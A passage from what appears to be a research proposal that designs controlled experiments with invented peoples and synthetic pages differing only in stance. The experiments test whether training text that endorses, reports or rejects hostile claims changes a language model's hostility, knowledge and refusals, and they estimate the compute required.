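A test of a stance scorer should vary only the stance. Invented peoples make this possible because a model can't have learned about them elsewhere. The developer would choose four, such as the Velnians, Oldrans, Sarnites and Tembrians, and have a language model write letters, news reports, memoirs and forum posts about each. One version of each page would endorse a hostile claim about the people, a second would report it neutrally and a third would reject it, all with the same quotations, facts and length. A fourth set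 of pages would describe the people without the claim.

Each model would read about all four peoples, with a different treatment for each:

| Model | Velnians | Oldrans | Sarnites | Tembrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Endorsed | Reported | Rejected | No claim |
| B | Reported | Rejected | No claim | Endorsed |
| C | Rejected | No claim | Endorsed | Reported |
| D | No claim | Endorsed | Reported | Rejected |

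Rotating the treatments prevents an unpleasant-sounding name from distorting the result. But hostility towards one people might spread to the others and hide a difference, so the experiment also needs four models in which all four peoples get the same treatment.

Before training, people should check a sample of the pages for their stance on harm. The developer should also delete the sentences that express that stance and test whether a classifier can still tell the versions apart. If it can, the versions also differ in something else, such as a preachy tone.

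The tests would follow the four measures at the start:

- **Recognising:** Can the model tell a new attack on the Velnians from a rebuttal that quotes it?
- **Producing:** When it continues a neutral opening about the Velnians, how often does the result endorse hostility? People should label a sample, since a toxicity classifier would count rebuttals.
- **Knowing:** Can it say who made the claim and how others answered?
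- **Refusing:** Does it decline to write a leaflet against the Velnians but agree to explain the history of such leaflets?

The developer should run the tests before and after identical training as an assistant, and again after a short fine-tuning run on hostile posts about an unrelated group.

If the endorsed, reported and rejected versions all increase hostile continuations by the same amount, compared with pages without the claim, then the model learns hostility from depiction alone, and keeping documents that discuss harm does real harm to the model. If only the endorsed version increases them, a filter should judge documents by their stance. The rejected version might even reduce hostile continuations, in which case each rebuttal that a scorer wrongly drops makes the model more hostile as well as less informed.

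A second run should replace the hostile claim with a harmless procedure that can be checked, such as an invented dye recipe, with some pages recommending it and others warning against it. The results for insecure code and invented drugs suggest that a page's stance should make little difference to whether the model can repeat the steps.

These experiments need little compute by the standards of the field. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 processors, which is at most 192 processor-hours. Training eight such models three times each would take about 4,600 processor-hours, less than a quarter of the roughly 20,000 that Tice and colleagues used for a single run. The risk with models this small is a false negative. When Minder and colleagues moved from a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens to one with 3 billion parameters trained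 on 500 billion, the improvement on unfamiliar moral dilemmas from their comments grew from about 2 points to 18. If the small models show no effect of stance, the developer should repeat at least the endorsed and rejected versions with a larger model.
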